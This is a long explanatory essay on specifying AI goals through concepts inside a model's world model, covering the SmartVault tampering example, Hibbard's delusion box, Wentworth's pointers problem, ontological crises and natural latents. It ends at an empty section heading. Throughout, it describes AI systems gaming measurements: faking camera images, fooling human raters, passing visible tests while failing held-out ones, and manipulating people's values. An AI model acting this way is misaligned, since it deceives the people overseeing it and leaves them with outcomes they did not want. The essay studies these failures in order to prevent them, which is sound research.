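# Telling an AI what to do by pointing to concepts inside its learned model

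## Asking for an outcome by referring to a concept inside a model

A machine-learning model trained to predict what happens next computes many quantities that nobody programmed into it, and some of them track things in the world. A traffic model may compute a number that rises and falls with crowding at a junction where no sensor counts cars. One proposal in AI safety research is to state goals in terms of such quantities. A person would ask for a diamond to really be in a room, and the request would refer to whatever inside the model tracks whether it is there. The person would not need to know how the model stores that fact, or how the system plans to keep the diamond there.

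### Basic terms

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers or uses internally but does not observe directly. For someone who can see only a neighbour's lit window and parked car, whether the neighbour is at home is a latent variable.

A world model is the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. A commuter's world model of her route to work includes streets she can't currently see and lets her estimate what will happen if she leaves ten minutes late. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the state of the environment, the observation an agent receives, and the latent representation the agent computes from its past observations and actions. If a camera monitors a diamond in a guarded room, the state includes the diamond's location, the observation is the camera image, and the latent representation includes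 what the model has inferred about the diamond. This representation can be wrong about the diamond even when the model predicts the camera image well.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at one of its layers for a given input. For example, when a phone sorts photos, its network turns each picture into a series of long lists of numbers before it produces a label such as "beach", and those lists are the activations for that picture.

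A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. The common linear kind has the formula $Wh + b$, as in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), where $h$ is the list of activations and training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$. The output is a readout, which is a score or answer computed from activations and meant to indicate whether a concept applies. The main warning about probes is that they can succeed on information the model never uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one check for this, in which researchers delete the direction a probe has found and measure how much the model's performance changes.

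### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary building, the SmartVault, built to protect a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, and because its owner cannot work out how to operate them against a skilled thief, an AI system does so instead. Given the camera's footage and a candidate sequence of actions, a learned predictor predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through many candidate sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

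A person can follow some of the sequences, but many others, including some of the most effective, are far too complicated to follow. The search can't distinguish a sequence that keeps the diamond safe from one that lets it be taken and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, because both produce the same video and get the same score.

The predictor is better placed than the people to detect tampering. To forecast correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it "knows" about the tampering in such cases, though they don't define the word formally. Their inference is plausible but limited. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that training a model to forecast observations encourages it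 to represent the true state of a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that state. For example, training would encourage the predictor to keep track of the real diamond if the camera were filming a fake screen that might tear next week, but not if it were filming a replica so good that no later footage could ever differ.

Installing more cameras helps for a while, and Christiano and colleagues recommend it. But they don't rely on it, partly because a sufficiently capable search might defeat all the sensors together, and partly because they would rather not live with a system that constantly looks for ways around its owners' instruments. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for testing this problem, each with several measurements that give evidence about whether an outcome occurred. The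 task is to distinguish cases where every measurement is good because the outcome occurred from cases where tampering made them all look good.

### Four ways to state the goal

The owner could ask for a sensor reading, such as the camera showing a diamond. This is easy to specify, but an AI could satisfy it without a real diamond being there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds visible in a goal area. The agent can also add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped pictures to its camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

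Programming agents show the same structure today. Their training relies mostly on automated tests, and according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers treat passing the tests as the reward for solving the task. To measure what these tests miss, *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a specification and a visible set of tests, then runs held-out tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passes nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the held-out ones, and the gap grows by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

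Human approval of the predicted video is a somewhat better goal, since a person can notice oddities that a simple diamond detector would miss. But the person still sees only the video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot and rewarded it for grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. That worked because they could see what had gone wrong, which the SmartVault's owner cannot do.

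A hand-written definition leaves the camera out of the goal. Diamond seems an unusually good candidate, because a programmer could measure how much of it there is by counting each carbon atom that has covalent bonds to four more carbon atoms. The essay *Ontology identification* explains that this still fails because somebody has to locate the carbon atoms inside the predictor, and no general method exists for doing that in an arbitrary predictor. Its example is AIXI, an idealised agent with enormous computing power that considers every program that could be generating its sensory input. The designers know how to read such a program's final output, because it has to match the webcam's format, but they don't know how to read anything else in the program.

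Suppose they fix the format in advance, so that every atom is a token, carbon has type 6, and the goal counts type-6 tokens bound to four others. This works until the agent meets evidence of nuclear physics. It can only consider hypotheses in which the world is made of classical atoms, so its best explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the supposed universe outside that computer. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world, and here the definition of diamond was tied to an ontology that the evidence overturned. A real system would probably run into a milder version of this problem long before it discovered any new physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

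The remaining option is to use the model's own variable for where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues give a simple example of how this could work. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position in space. A person thinks of location in coarser terms, such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A short procedure connects the two: it searches the positions for the diamond, then checks which of the person's terms describes its location. The goal is for the result to be "inside the SmartVault". Putting a picture over the lens changes the predicted video but not this result, and nobody has to guess the model's format in advance.

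The drawback is that the request now needs a pointer, which is whatever identifies the variable in the model that the request refers to. A pointer might be a set of labelled examples, a sentence, or a direction in the space of activations. In the simple case above, it is a few lines of code. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about networks in which a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself.

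### What people do and do not have to understand

"Without full understanding" means that the evaluators don't need to fully understand the plan or how the model encodes information. If the answer to "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no, they can reject a plan without learning how the theft would have worked. They also don't need to know which activations carry the answer, or in what form.

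The person asking still has to know what they are asking for. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions that already mean something to the person asking, and that someone who understood what was happening could answer without ambiguity. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly robbed the vault, but the word "robbery" does not clearly cover replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with fresh carbon over many years. Access to the model's variables would not settle what the owner wanted in that second case. The owner also needs grounds for trusting the pointer. That can take far less than decoding the network, but the proposal still requires some knowledge about the model.

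### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The idea is about a decade older than the SmartVault. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard responded to an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. If an agent's utility is a reward signal it observes, it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while without the box it expects less than 1 on average. Once exploration has made the agent confident enough that the box exists, using it is the better choice.

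Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the model. He motivates this with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy, on the strength of his mental model and not of anything he currently sees. Since he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would spoil the model. Formally,

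$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $q_0$ is the learned model, and $z$ runs over the possible histories of the model's internal states. The agent scores each way the hidden facts might be, and weights the score by how probable the model makes it.

Hibbard's main example is a small environment with three true-or-false variables. They normally step through a repeating cycle of seven configurations, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that one of them is flipped. The agent observes two of the variables, and it can switch on a box that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. During a training period it gets good evidence for a third variable, because two true-or-false variables cannot produce a seven-step cycle, and because the cycle turns out to have continued while the box was on. The goal, written before the agent learns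 any of this, gives a score of 1 when a certain action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. Hibbard shows that this agent leaves the box off, because with the box on it would miss the random flips and its guesses about the hidden variable would get worse. In a second example, where the specification picks out a variable that the agent does observe, the expected score is 0.875 with the box off and 0.5 with it on.

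Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof about a broad class of agents. They are also somewhat special, because both agents earn their score by guessing correctly, which makes accurate observation valuable in itself. A vault guard's score would instead depend on where the diamond is. The history $h$ protects that agent from self-deception because it includes the agent's own actions, so a good model takes the tampering into account and a fake picture does not raise the probability that the diamond is safe. This protection depends on the model being good, as Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* with the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer.

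The largest gap is that Hibbard assumes some algorithm will match a specification such as "John Smith is healthy" to the right structure in the learned model, but does not say how. He notes that a specification may match nothing, or several things. In his toy world, a short phrase picks out one variable from a list of three, but a large neural network has no such list.

### Four conditions

A request that refers to a concept inside a model does what the person meant only if four things hold.

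1. The concept exists in the model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent which does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's policy. This is good evidence that capable systems have something to point at. The theorem concerns how the environment changes in response to actions, however, and a model could get that right with variables that do not line up with "diamond" or "room".

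2. People can find it. High probe accuracy is weak evidence here. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports reruns of published probing analyses with static word embeddings, which give each word the same numbers whatever the context, and these passed the controls that the original studies had used to rule out a purely verbal explanation. Labelled examples have a further weakness, since they may pick out what a person watching the video would believe instead of what is true.

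3. The system pursues it. A readout that correctly reports a missing diamond protects nothing unless the choice of actions depends on it. Some planners have an obvious place to put a goal of this kind: Zhu describes agents that search for the actions whose predicted latent representation ends up closest to the representation of a desired outcome. Even then, if the designer produces that target by encoding a photograph of a diamond, and the encoder gives a faked scene the same representation, the goal has turned back into a sensor reading.

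4. The link holds under optimisation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* restates Hibbard's proposal as reward computed from an agent's belief state, and finds that it works only if the reward function interprets those states correctly. Otherwise the agent can gain reward by entering states that the function misreads, and training a model against a readout of its own activations raises a similar danger. Further learning can also break the link without any gaming. One version of a predictive model might encode 90 per cent confidence that the diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the earlier version would then favour losing the diamond.

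## What a person's concepts refer to in the world

A pointer is supposed to connect a person's concept to a variable in the model. This assumes that the concept refers to something definite, an assumption that seems safe for "diamond" but not for every concept. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argued that even a perfectly rational person can value things that an AI has no clear way to look up in the world. He considered this the main conceptual obstacle to building AI that does what people want, except for AI that purely imitates people.

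### The argument

Wentworth starts from a simplified person. Her world model is a causal graph, which is a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects, and she picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid do(A = a)\right]$$

Here $X$ stands for all the variables in her model, and $u$ measures how good she considers each possible state of the world. $do(A = a)$ means that she sets the action herself, so she uses the model to trace only the action's effects. The expectation averages over everything she is unsure about.

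Nobody is really like this, but the assumption is useful because it separates what she values ($u$) from what she believes (the probabilities). It also shows that the problem arises even for someone who reasons perfectly, so human bias is not the cause. Giving her several conflicting utility functions wouldn't remove the problem, because each of them would still need inputs.

Her model can describe a world much bigger than her head because she works out only the parts she needs to answer a question. Similarly, a computer program can define an infinite list but compute only the entries it needs. If her utility is a sum $f(X_1) + f(X_2) + \dots$ over everybody's happiness, and her choice affects only $X_3$, she can compare her options from $f(X_3)$ alone. So her utility can depend on variables she will never compute, including the happiness of people she doesn't know exist.

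The next premise is that the inputs to a person's utility function $u$ are mostly latent variables. She cares about people, trees and cars, but her eyes receive only light, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. If her utility were a function of her sensory input instead, there would be nothing to translate, because engineers could give an AI the same input in the same format.

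She also cares about the true values of these variables, not her estimates of them. Suppose she pays a company to engrave her name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the company skips the engraving, she will never find out, but she still won't have got what she wanted. So people can object to deception even when they will never discover it. Without this premise, the AI's task would be easy to state, but the results would be terrible for her, because the AI could simply raise her estimate of $u$ by any means that worked.

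Finally, the variables are defined only inside her model. The inputs to $u$ are things like "tree" and "happy", which belong to her way of dividing up the world. They cannot be the complete physical state of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. If everyone, including the AI, already agreed on what these variables were, finding their values would be an ordinary measurement problem, though perhaps a hard one.

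Together the premises leave an AI with two bad options. Consider a patient who believes that health is a balance of four bodily fluids and who wants hers balanced. If the AI adopts her world model, it can represent what she wants, but it predicts badly and may recommend bleeding her. It would predict well using modern medicine, but that model has no variable for the balance of the fluids, so the AI cannot evaluate her utility function. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in hers, and what "correspond" means.

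Wentworth doesn't think the problem always has a solution. For example, nothing in the world corresponds to the concept of a perpetual motion machine. But he expects some concepts to carry over from one world model to another. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree helps it predict others. In his later work on natural latents, he tries to determine when two models must share a variable like this.

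### Two vaults that look the same

A person's estimate of utility can be far from the true utility. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault gets utility 100 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. In one possible world the diamond is on its pedestal, and in another a thief has taken it and hung a photograph in front of the camera. The camera records the same image in both. The owner knows the image could be faked, so when she sees a diamond she assigns probability 0.95 to its being in the vault. Her estimated utility is therefore $0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 0 = 95$ in both worlds, while the true utility is 100 in the first and 0 in the second.

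Suppose an AI has to choose between two plans. The first is to guard the diamond, which works nine times in ten. When it fails, the owner sees an empty pedestal and is certain the diamond is gone. The second is to hang up the photograph and neglect to guard the diamond.

| | Guard the diamond | Hang up the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diamond stays | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Owner's average estimate | 85.5 | 95 |
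| Average true utility | 90 | 20 |

An AI that maximises her estimate hangs up the photograph. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this gap for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training rewards what they prefer. They define the overestimation error as the amount by which a person's estimate exceeds the true value. In the example, it averages 76 under the photograph plan and 0 under the guarding plan. They prove that, when each state of the world always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't has at least one of two faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. Either it leads people to overestimate its value more, or it gives up real value to stop them from underestimating it.

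The gap would close if the owner knew which plan the AI was following. If she were told about the photograph plan, she would lower her probability to 0.2 and her estimate to 20, which is correct. Lang and colleagues say the same of a person who reasons perfectly and knows the exact policy, but they call this case unrealistic.

A more practical idea is to work backwards from her ratings to her values. Let $a$ be the utility of a real diamond and $b$ the utility of a missing one. If the designers know her beliefs, her rating of the diamond image gives $0.95a + 0.05b = 95$, and her rating of the empty pedestal gives $b = 0$, so $a = 100$. This recovers her values even though she can't tell the two worlds apart. But suppose she would also mind if a guard got hurt out of sight, and she assumes on seeing any image that nobody did. Then her ratings would be the same however much she minded, and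 no amount of feedback would reveal how much that was.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the general condition under which feedback determines a person's values. They treat those values as a weighted sum of features, such as "diamond present" or "guard hurt". Feedback determines the values if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the person believes are present across the various observations. In a small simulated test by Lang and colleagues, accounting for the person's beliefs led to the truly best policy in three cases out of four where ordinary training had missed it, though they attributed one of the three to luck.

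This is useful progress, but it doesn't solve the pointers problem, because the calculation assumes designers already have a function that takes what happened and returns how strongly each of her features was present. That function is most of what Wentworth was asking for. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of a person's features. They tentatively suggest using the internal features of a large pretrained model instead, which would work if a linear map could turn those features into hers in a way that fits her beliefs.

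### Hidden atrocities, strangers and ghosts

Wentworth's opening example is an AI that learns a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that rarely makes the news. None of her pictures shows it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In pictures from a few other worlds, she sees mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts. She ranks those worlds low, and the AI concludes that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

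The AI could instead describe the actions it might take and ask the person to rank them. This would work if she had unlimited computing power and an accurate world model that could represent everything the AI might do. Someone in the Middle Ages, for example, could not have ranked a proposal for genetic engineering, because their world model could not represent it.

The genocide example is a strong reason to care about true values over estimates. It is weaker evidence that reference is the difficulty, because the person and the AI could agree completely on what a killing is while she lacks information. Wentworth notes that his diagnosis assumes a solution to the pointers problem, since her estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value for it to differ from.

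Her choices also can't show how much she values the happiness of people they don't noticeably affect, even if she always chooses perfectly. Donations and votes reveal something about how she values distant strangers, but nothing about how she values people who lived a thousand years ago. Even when she can affect people, an observer learns little. If she can give a dollar to one of a hundred people and picks the third, the observer learns which option she ranks first but not how she ranks the other ninety-nine. This is a serious problem for using behaviour as the pointer. It may be less serious for using a model's own variables, since a stranger's happiness is the same kind of thing as a neighbour's, and a pointer that worked for neighbours could also work for strangers.

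A person's concept may refer to nothing, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts. This alone gives the AI nothing to do. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) imagines a harder case, in which almost everyone in a community tries to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy and justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what the ghosts would feel. Discovering that there are no ghosts would then matter a great deal. An AI could still handle this if it had learned how these people would revise their values on finding out, so Demski adds that they wouldn't trust their own revision. They might keep their values and drop the explanation. They might drop everything they had explained by ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out what they would have valued if they had never believed in ghosts.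 No fact about the world determines which of these is right, and the people themselves would want time and help to think about it.

One can reasonably doubt that many values depend this heavily on a single mistaken belief. A parent who stopped believing in ghosts would presumably still protect her children. But the worry applies to much more than superstition, because very few everyday concepts appear in fundamental physics, and an AI might predict the world accurately without using them.

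### Demski's variations

Demski wrote his essay partly because people were using the name "pointers problem" for several different problems. In the background he puts Goodhart's law, here the claim that optimising an approximation of what you value usually turns out badly unless the approximation is extremely close. He then lists five problems:

- Amplified values: people can't inspect a whole universe, so an option can look good to them without being good. Somebody has to say what it would mean for a person to evaluate it better than she actually can, for example by judging a debate between AIs.
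- Compressed pointers: nobody can write out human values in full, so designers need a small amount of information that leads a system to learn the rest.
- Identifiability: too many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behaviour. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this, since a simple explanation can get the values exactly backwards.
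- Ontology mismatch: even a perfect record of someone's values is written in terms of her ontology, and the AI may use a different one. Demski takes this to be Wentworth's main subject.
- Manipulation: an AI that is told to satisfy human values, while still unsure what they are, may gain by changing them into values that are easier to satisfy.

His example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition behind many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. In the example, people can only think of depression as a single condition, while an AI's model contains only the linked problems. The people want depression gone. The AI should not simply convince them that it is gone, and it would treat their depression badly if it adopted their cruder model.

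Wentworth's approach translates between the two ontologies as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case he would like the system to fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He also sees no strong reason for the person to want a translation. She wants an AI whose estimate of depression tracks the truth, as she conceives of it. She could even come to trust that estimate more than her own, as she might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression. Demski therefore suggests that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, according to those people's own beliefs, track the things they care about.

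Demski requires the AI's estimate to correlate with the true value rather than agree with the person's estimate, because an AI aiming for agreement would gain by fooling her. This seems right, and it makes the ghost and depression cases more manageable, because she can judge whether to trust the AI without understanding its ontology. But an AI that can influence the evidence she relies on can also influence her trust.

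### Carrying a utility function to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studied the same mismatch earlier than Wentworth's essay, but within a single agent. An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new world model in which its goal, defined by the old model, no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc's example resembles the diamond defined by carbon atoms. An agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to its observations, but de Blanc rejects that solution because an agent could manipulate its reward signal, just as it could manipulate a camera reading.

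His alternative is a map $\phi$ that assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. The agent values the new state at the average utility of the old states it maps to. Both models have finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

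A good map should let either model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The translation back uses a second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. De Blanc chooses the two maps together to minimise the total error (with a misprint in the observation terms corrected here):

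$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the columns of the matrices. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The calculation depends only on how each model behaves, not on how its states are labeled.

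De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting values, found a best map that matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

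This test is easy because the agent can see when it has reached an end. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. The same map then gives utility 1 to the fourth of the five cells and 0.496 to the third. The map favours the correct cell if the programmers wanted the agent one step from the right-hand end, but if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, the third cell is correct. The old utility function doesn't distinguish between these goals, because both descriptions referred to the same cell in the old corridor.

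De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. It also needs both models as explicit tables of states, which a trained neural network doesn't provide. The search always returns some map, even for an agent whose old model contained happy ghosts, though perhaps with a high remaining error. Demski's objection to using the best available translation also applies here.

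In a review of Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out how similar the two problems are and suggested a different starting point. A person is still learning, so they don't have one fixed world model. Kosoy gives them a loose framework that many detailed theories could fill in, and each theory must include its own map back to the framework. The person's utility then applies to every theory they might adopt, before they know which is true. This explains how someone can sensibly value things while being wrong about the details. It doesn't help if the framework itself is wrong, because the framework never changes.

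### Whether an English sentence is enough

One reader replied in the comments under Wentworth's essay that AI systems understand language. A highly capable AI will probably know very well what people mean by their words, and even what wiser versions of those people would want the words to refer to. If so, the sentence "keep the diamond in the room" would already pick out the right variable.

Wentworth answered that an AI can know what someone means without doing it. Suppose training has produced an AI that maximises how often a person presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what she has in mind, but it will still give her a design with unintended side effects if she is unlikely to notice them before she presses the button.

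The reader accepted this but called it a separate problem of motivation. An alien could talk with us until it fully shared our concept of happiness and still not care whether anyone was happy. Making the alien care is a different task from dealing with a child who believes in ghosts. The reader also complained that if a pointer has to be enough to make an AI act as we mean, "pointer" covers nearly all of alignment.

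Wentworth replied that even if the AI contains a matching variable, people may have no way to single it out, which they must do to build a training signal. He used "the pointers problem" to mean, roughly, the task of specifying what you want well enough that the specification would work if somebody could get the AI to follow it. The kind of specification needed depends on the system. An alien that obeys every command it understands needs only a precise sentence. If the alien learns only from rewards, the examples must reward the intended thing and nothing else. If it can be directed only through brain surgery, somebody has to find the right neurons.

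An AI that already follows instructions needs no theory of reference to pass the butter. It is a separate question whether an instruction refers to the same thing for the AI and the person giving it. The AI might "understand" a word in the sense that it has a variable covering the same things in the world as the person's concept, or only in the sense that it is very good at predicting how she will react to words. For example, its concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient way to produce fusion but leave out the safety features she takes for granted, and a long, friendly conversation might never reveal the omission.

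Correct answers to test questions don't show which kind of understanding a model has. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that many language model benchmarks are exams written for people. Such an exam is a valid test of a model only if the model would misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise the model could answer the questions correctly while having a concept that no person has. The difference matters most where people would be wrong, as they would be about the robbed vault.

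## When two different models must share a concept

Wentworth expected some concepts, such as "tree", to carry over from one world model to another. If "diamond" and "room" carry over too, the SmartVault's owner can expect her AI to contain something her request refers to, even though nobody designed its ontology. A theorem from 2025 gives conditions for recovering one model's latent variable from another's. Experiments on trained models support Wentworth's expectation for broad categories of visible things, but much less for fine distinctions and abstract ideas.

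### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information about part of the world that is relevant "far away" from it. A pan of boiling water contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the kitchen can predict nearly everything they care about from its volume and temperature. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are short summaries like this, and that a wide range of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. He argues that short summaries must often be enough, because otherwise science could not work as it does.

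The review *Natural Abstractions* separates this hypothesis from a particular mathematical account of natural summaries as information stored redundantly in the world. Either could be false even if the other is true. The mathematics might pick out summaries that trained networks never use, and networks might resemble one another only because people built them in similar ways.

### The natural latents theorem

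In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment but may use entirely different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the environment, such as two distant regions of a gas, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable. The theorem uses two conditions.

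Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent variable.

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy: each part alone determines the latent variable, so there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. You can find it by measuring either region of the gas, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict the other.

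The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, meaning that it explains everything the two parts have in common. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Bob's variable has a particular value. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But redundancy makes them equal every time, and two independent quantities can be equal every time only if neither varies. Two separate fair coins, for example, disagree half the time. So Alice's variable has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

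Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation because someone who knows $X_1$ gains nothing by learning it again. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so her variable must also be a function of $X_2$. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

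The case where Bob uses $X_1$ also shows that the theorem doesn't require him to represent Alice's variable explicitly. He might store only raw data and never compute her variable, which would still be a function of what he stores. That function could be long, and the theorem gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited room for intermediate results to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an intuition.

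Agreement is also a strong assumption, though Alice and Bob only have to agree about the two chosen parts. A patient who believes in four bodily fluids and a modern doctor predict different effects from bloodletting, so we can't apply the theorem to those predictions to connect their concepts of health.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single flip of a fair coin. Let $\epsilon_{med}$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share for someone who knows Bob's variable. Let $\epsilon_{red}$ be the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains, on average, after someone sees just one of the parts. The uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains for someone who knows Bob's is then at most

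$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

So small failures of the conditions produce only a small failure of translation. But these are averages, and a small average can hide a rare disagreement that matters a great deal. If two yes-or-no concepts disagree at random in one case in a thousand, knowing one leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other, yet that one case could be a stolen diamond whose absence is hidden by a photograph.

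### A coin and two batches of flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 20,000 times and splits the flips into two batches of 10,000. Let $p$ be the coin's probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before any flips. Then $p$ satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who knows $p$ can learn nothing about one batch from the other.

The coin's bias $p$ satisfies redundancy approximately. An estimate of $p$ from one batch has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/10{,}000}$, which is largest for a fair coin, at $0.5/100 = 0.005$. If the first batch has 62 per cent heads, the second will almost always have between 60 and 64 per cent.

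But no finite batch determines $p$ exactly, so applying the bound requires a coarser variable. Wentworth and Lorell use two batches of 1,000 flips and ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. With batches of 10,000, the uncertainty falls to about 0.018 bits. Since $p$ satisfies mediation exactly, by the theorem someone who knows $p$ then has at most about 0.037 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. An agent who tracks $p$ therefore has nearly all the information needed to answer the question, even if that agent has never thought about majorities.

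The majority is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If you know only that the first batch was mostly heads, learning that 90 per cent were heads would change your prediction for the second batch. So $p$ nearly determines the majority, but not vice versa.

The exact sequence of flips in the first batch fails redundancy instead. It satisfies mediation in the same trivial way as $X_1$, but we can learn almost nothing about the order of those flips from the second batch. If the coin is nearly fair, almost 10,000 bits of uncertainty remain. If Alice's concept were this sequence, Bob could predict the second batch about as well using $p$, and his model would not contain her concept.

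Rounding $p$ to the nearest tenth gives an intermediate case. Each batch is usually enough to determine the rounded value, but that value doesn't explain everything the batches share. If the first batch has 56 per cent heads, the second probably has about 56 per cent too, which rounding to 0.6 loses. Finer rounding improves mediation but makes redundancy worse. So even for a coin, the theorem guarantees a shared concept only up to some level of precision, which depends on how much evidence each batch provides.

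The vault example is harder. Suppose $X_1$ is the camera footage and $X_2$ is the reading of a scale under the diamond. Ordinarily, either one is enough to tell whether the diamond is there. But if a thief may have hung a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage is no longer enough, so redundancy fails in the case the owner is worried about. One could instead choose $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be the two halves of the diamond, since each half is enough to identify the material. But the owner and the AI would then have to agree about things that no sensor shows.

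### Do separately trained models agree?

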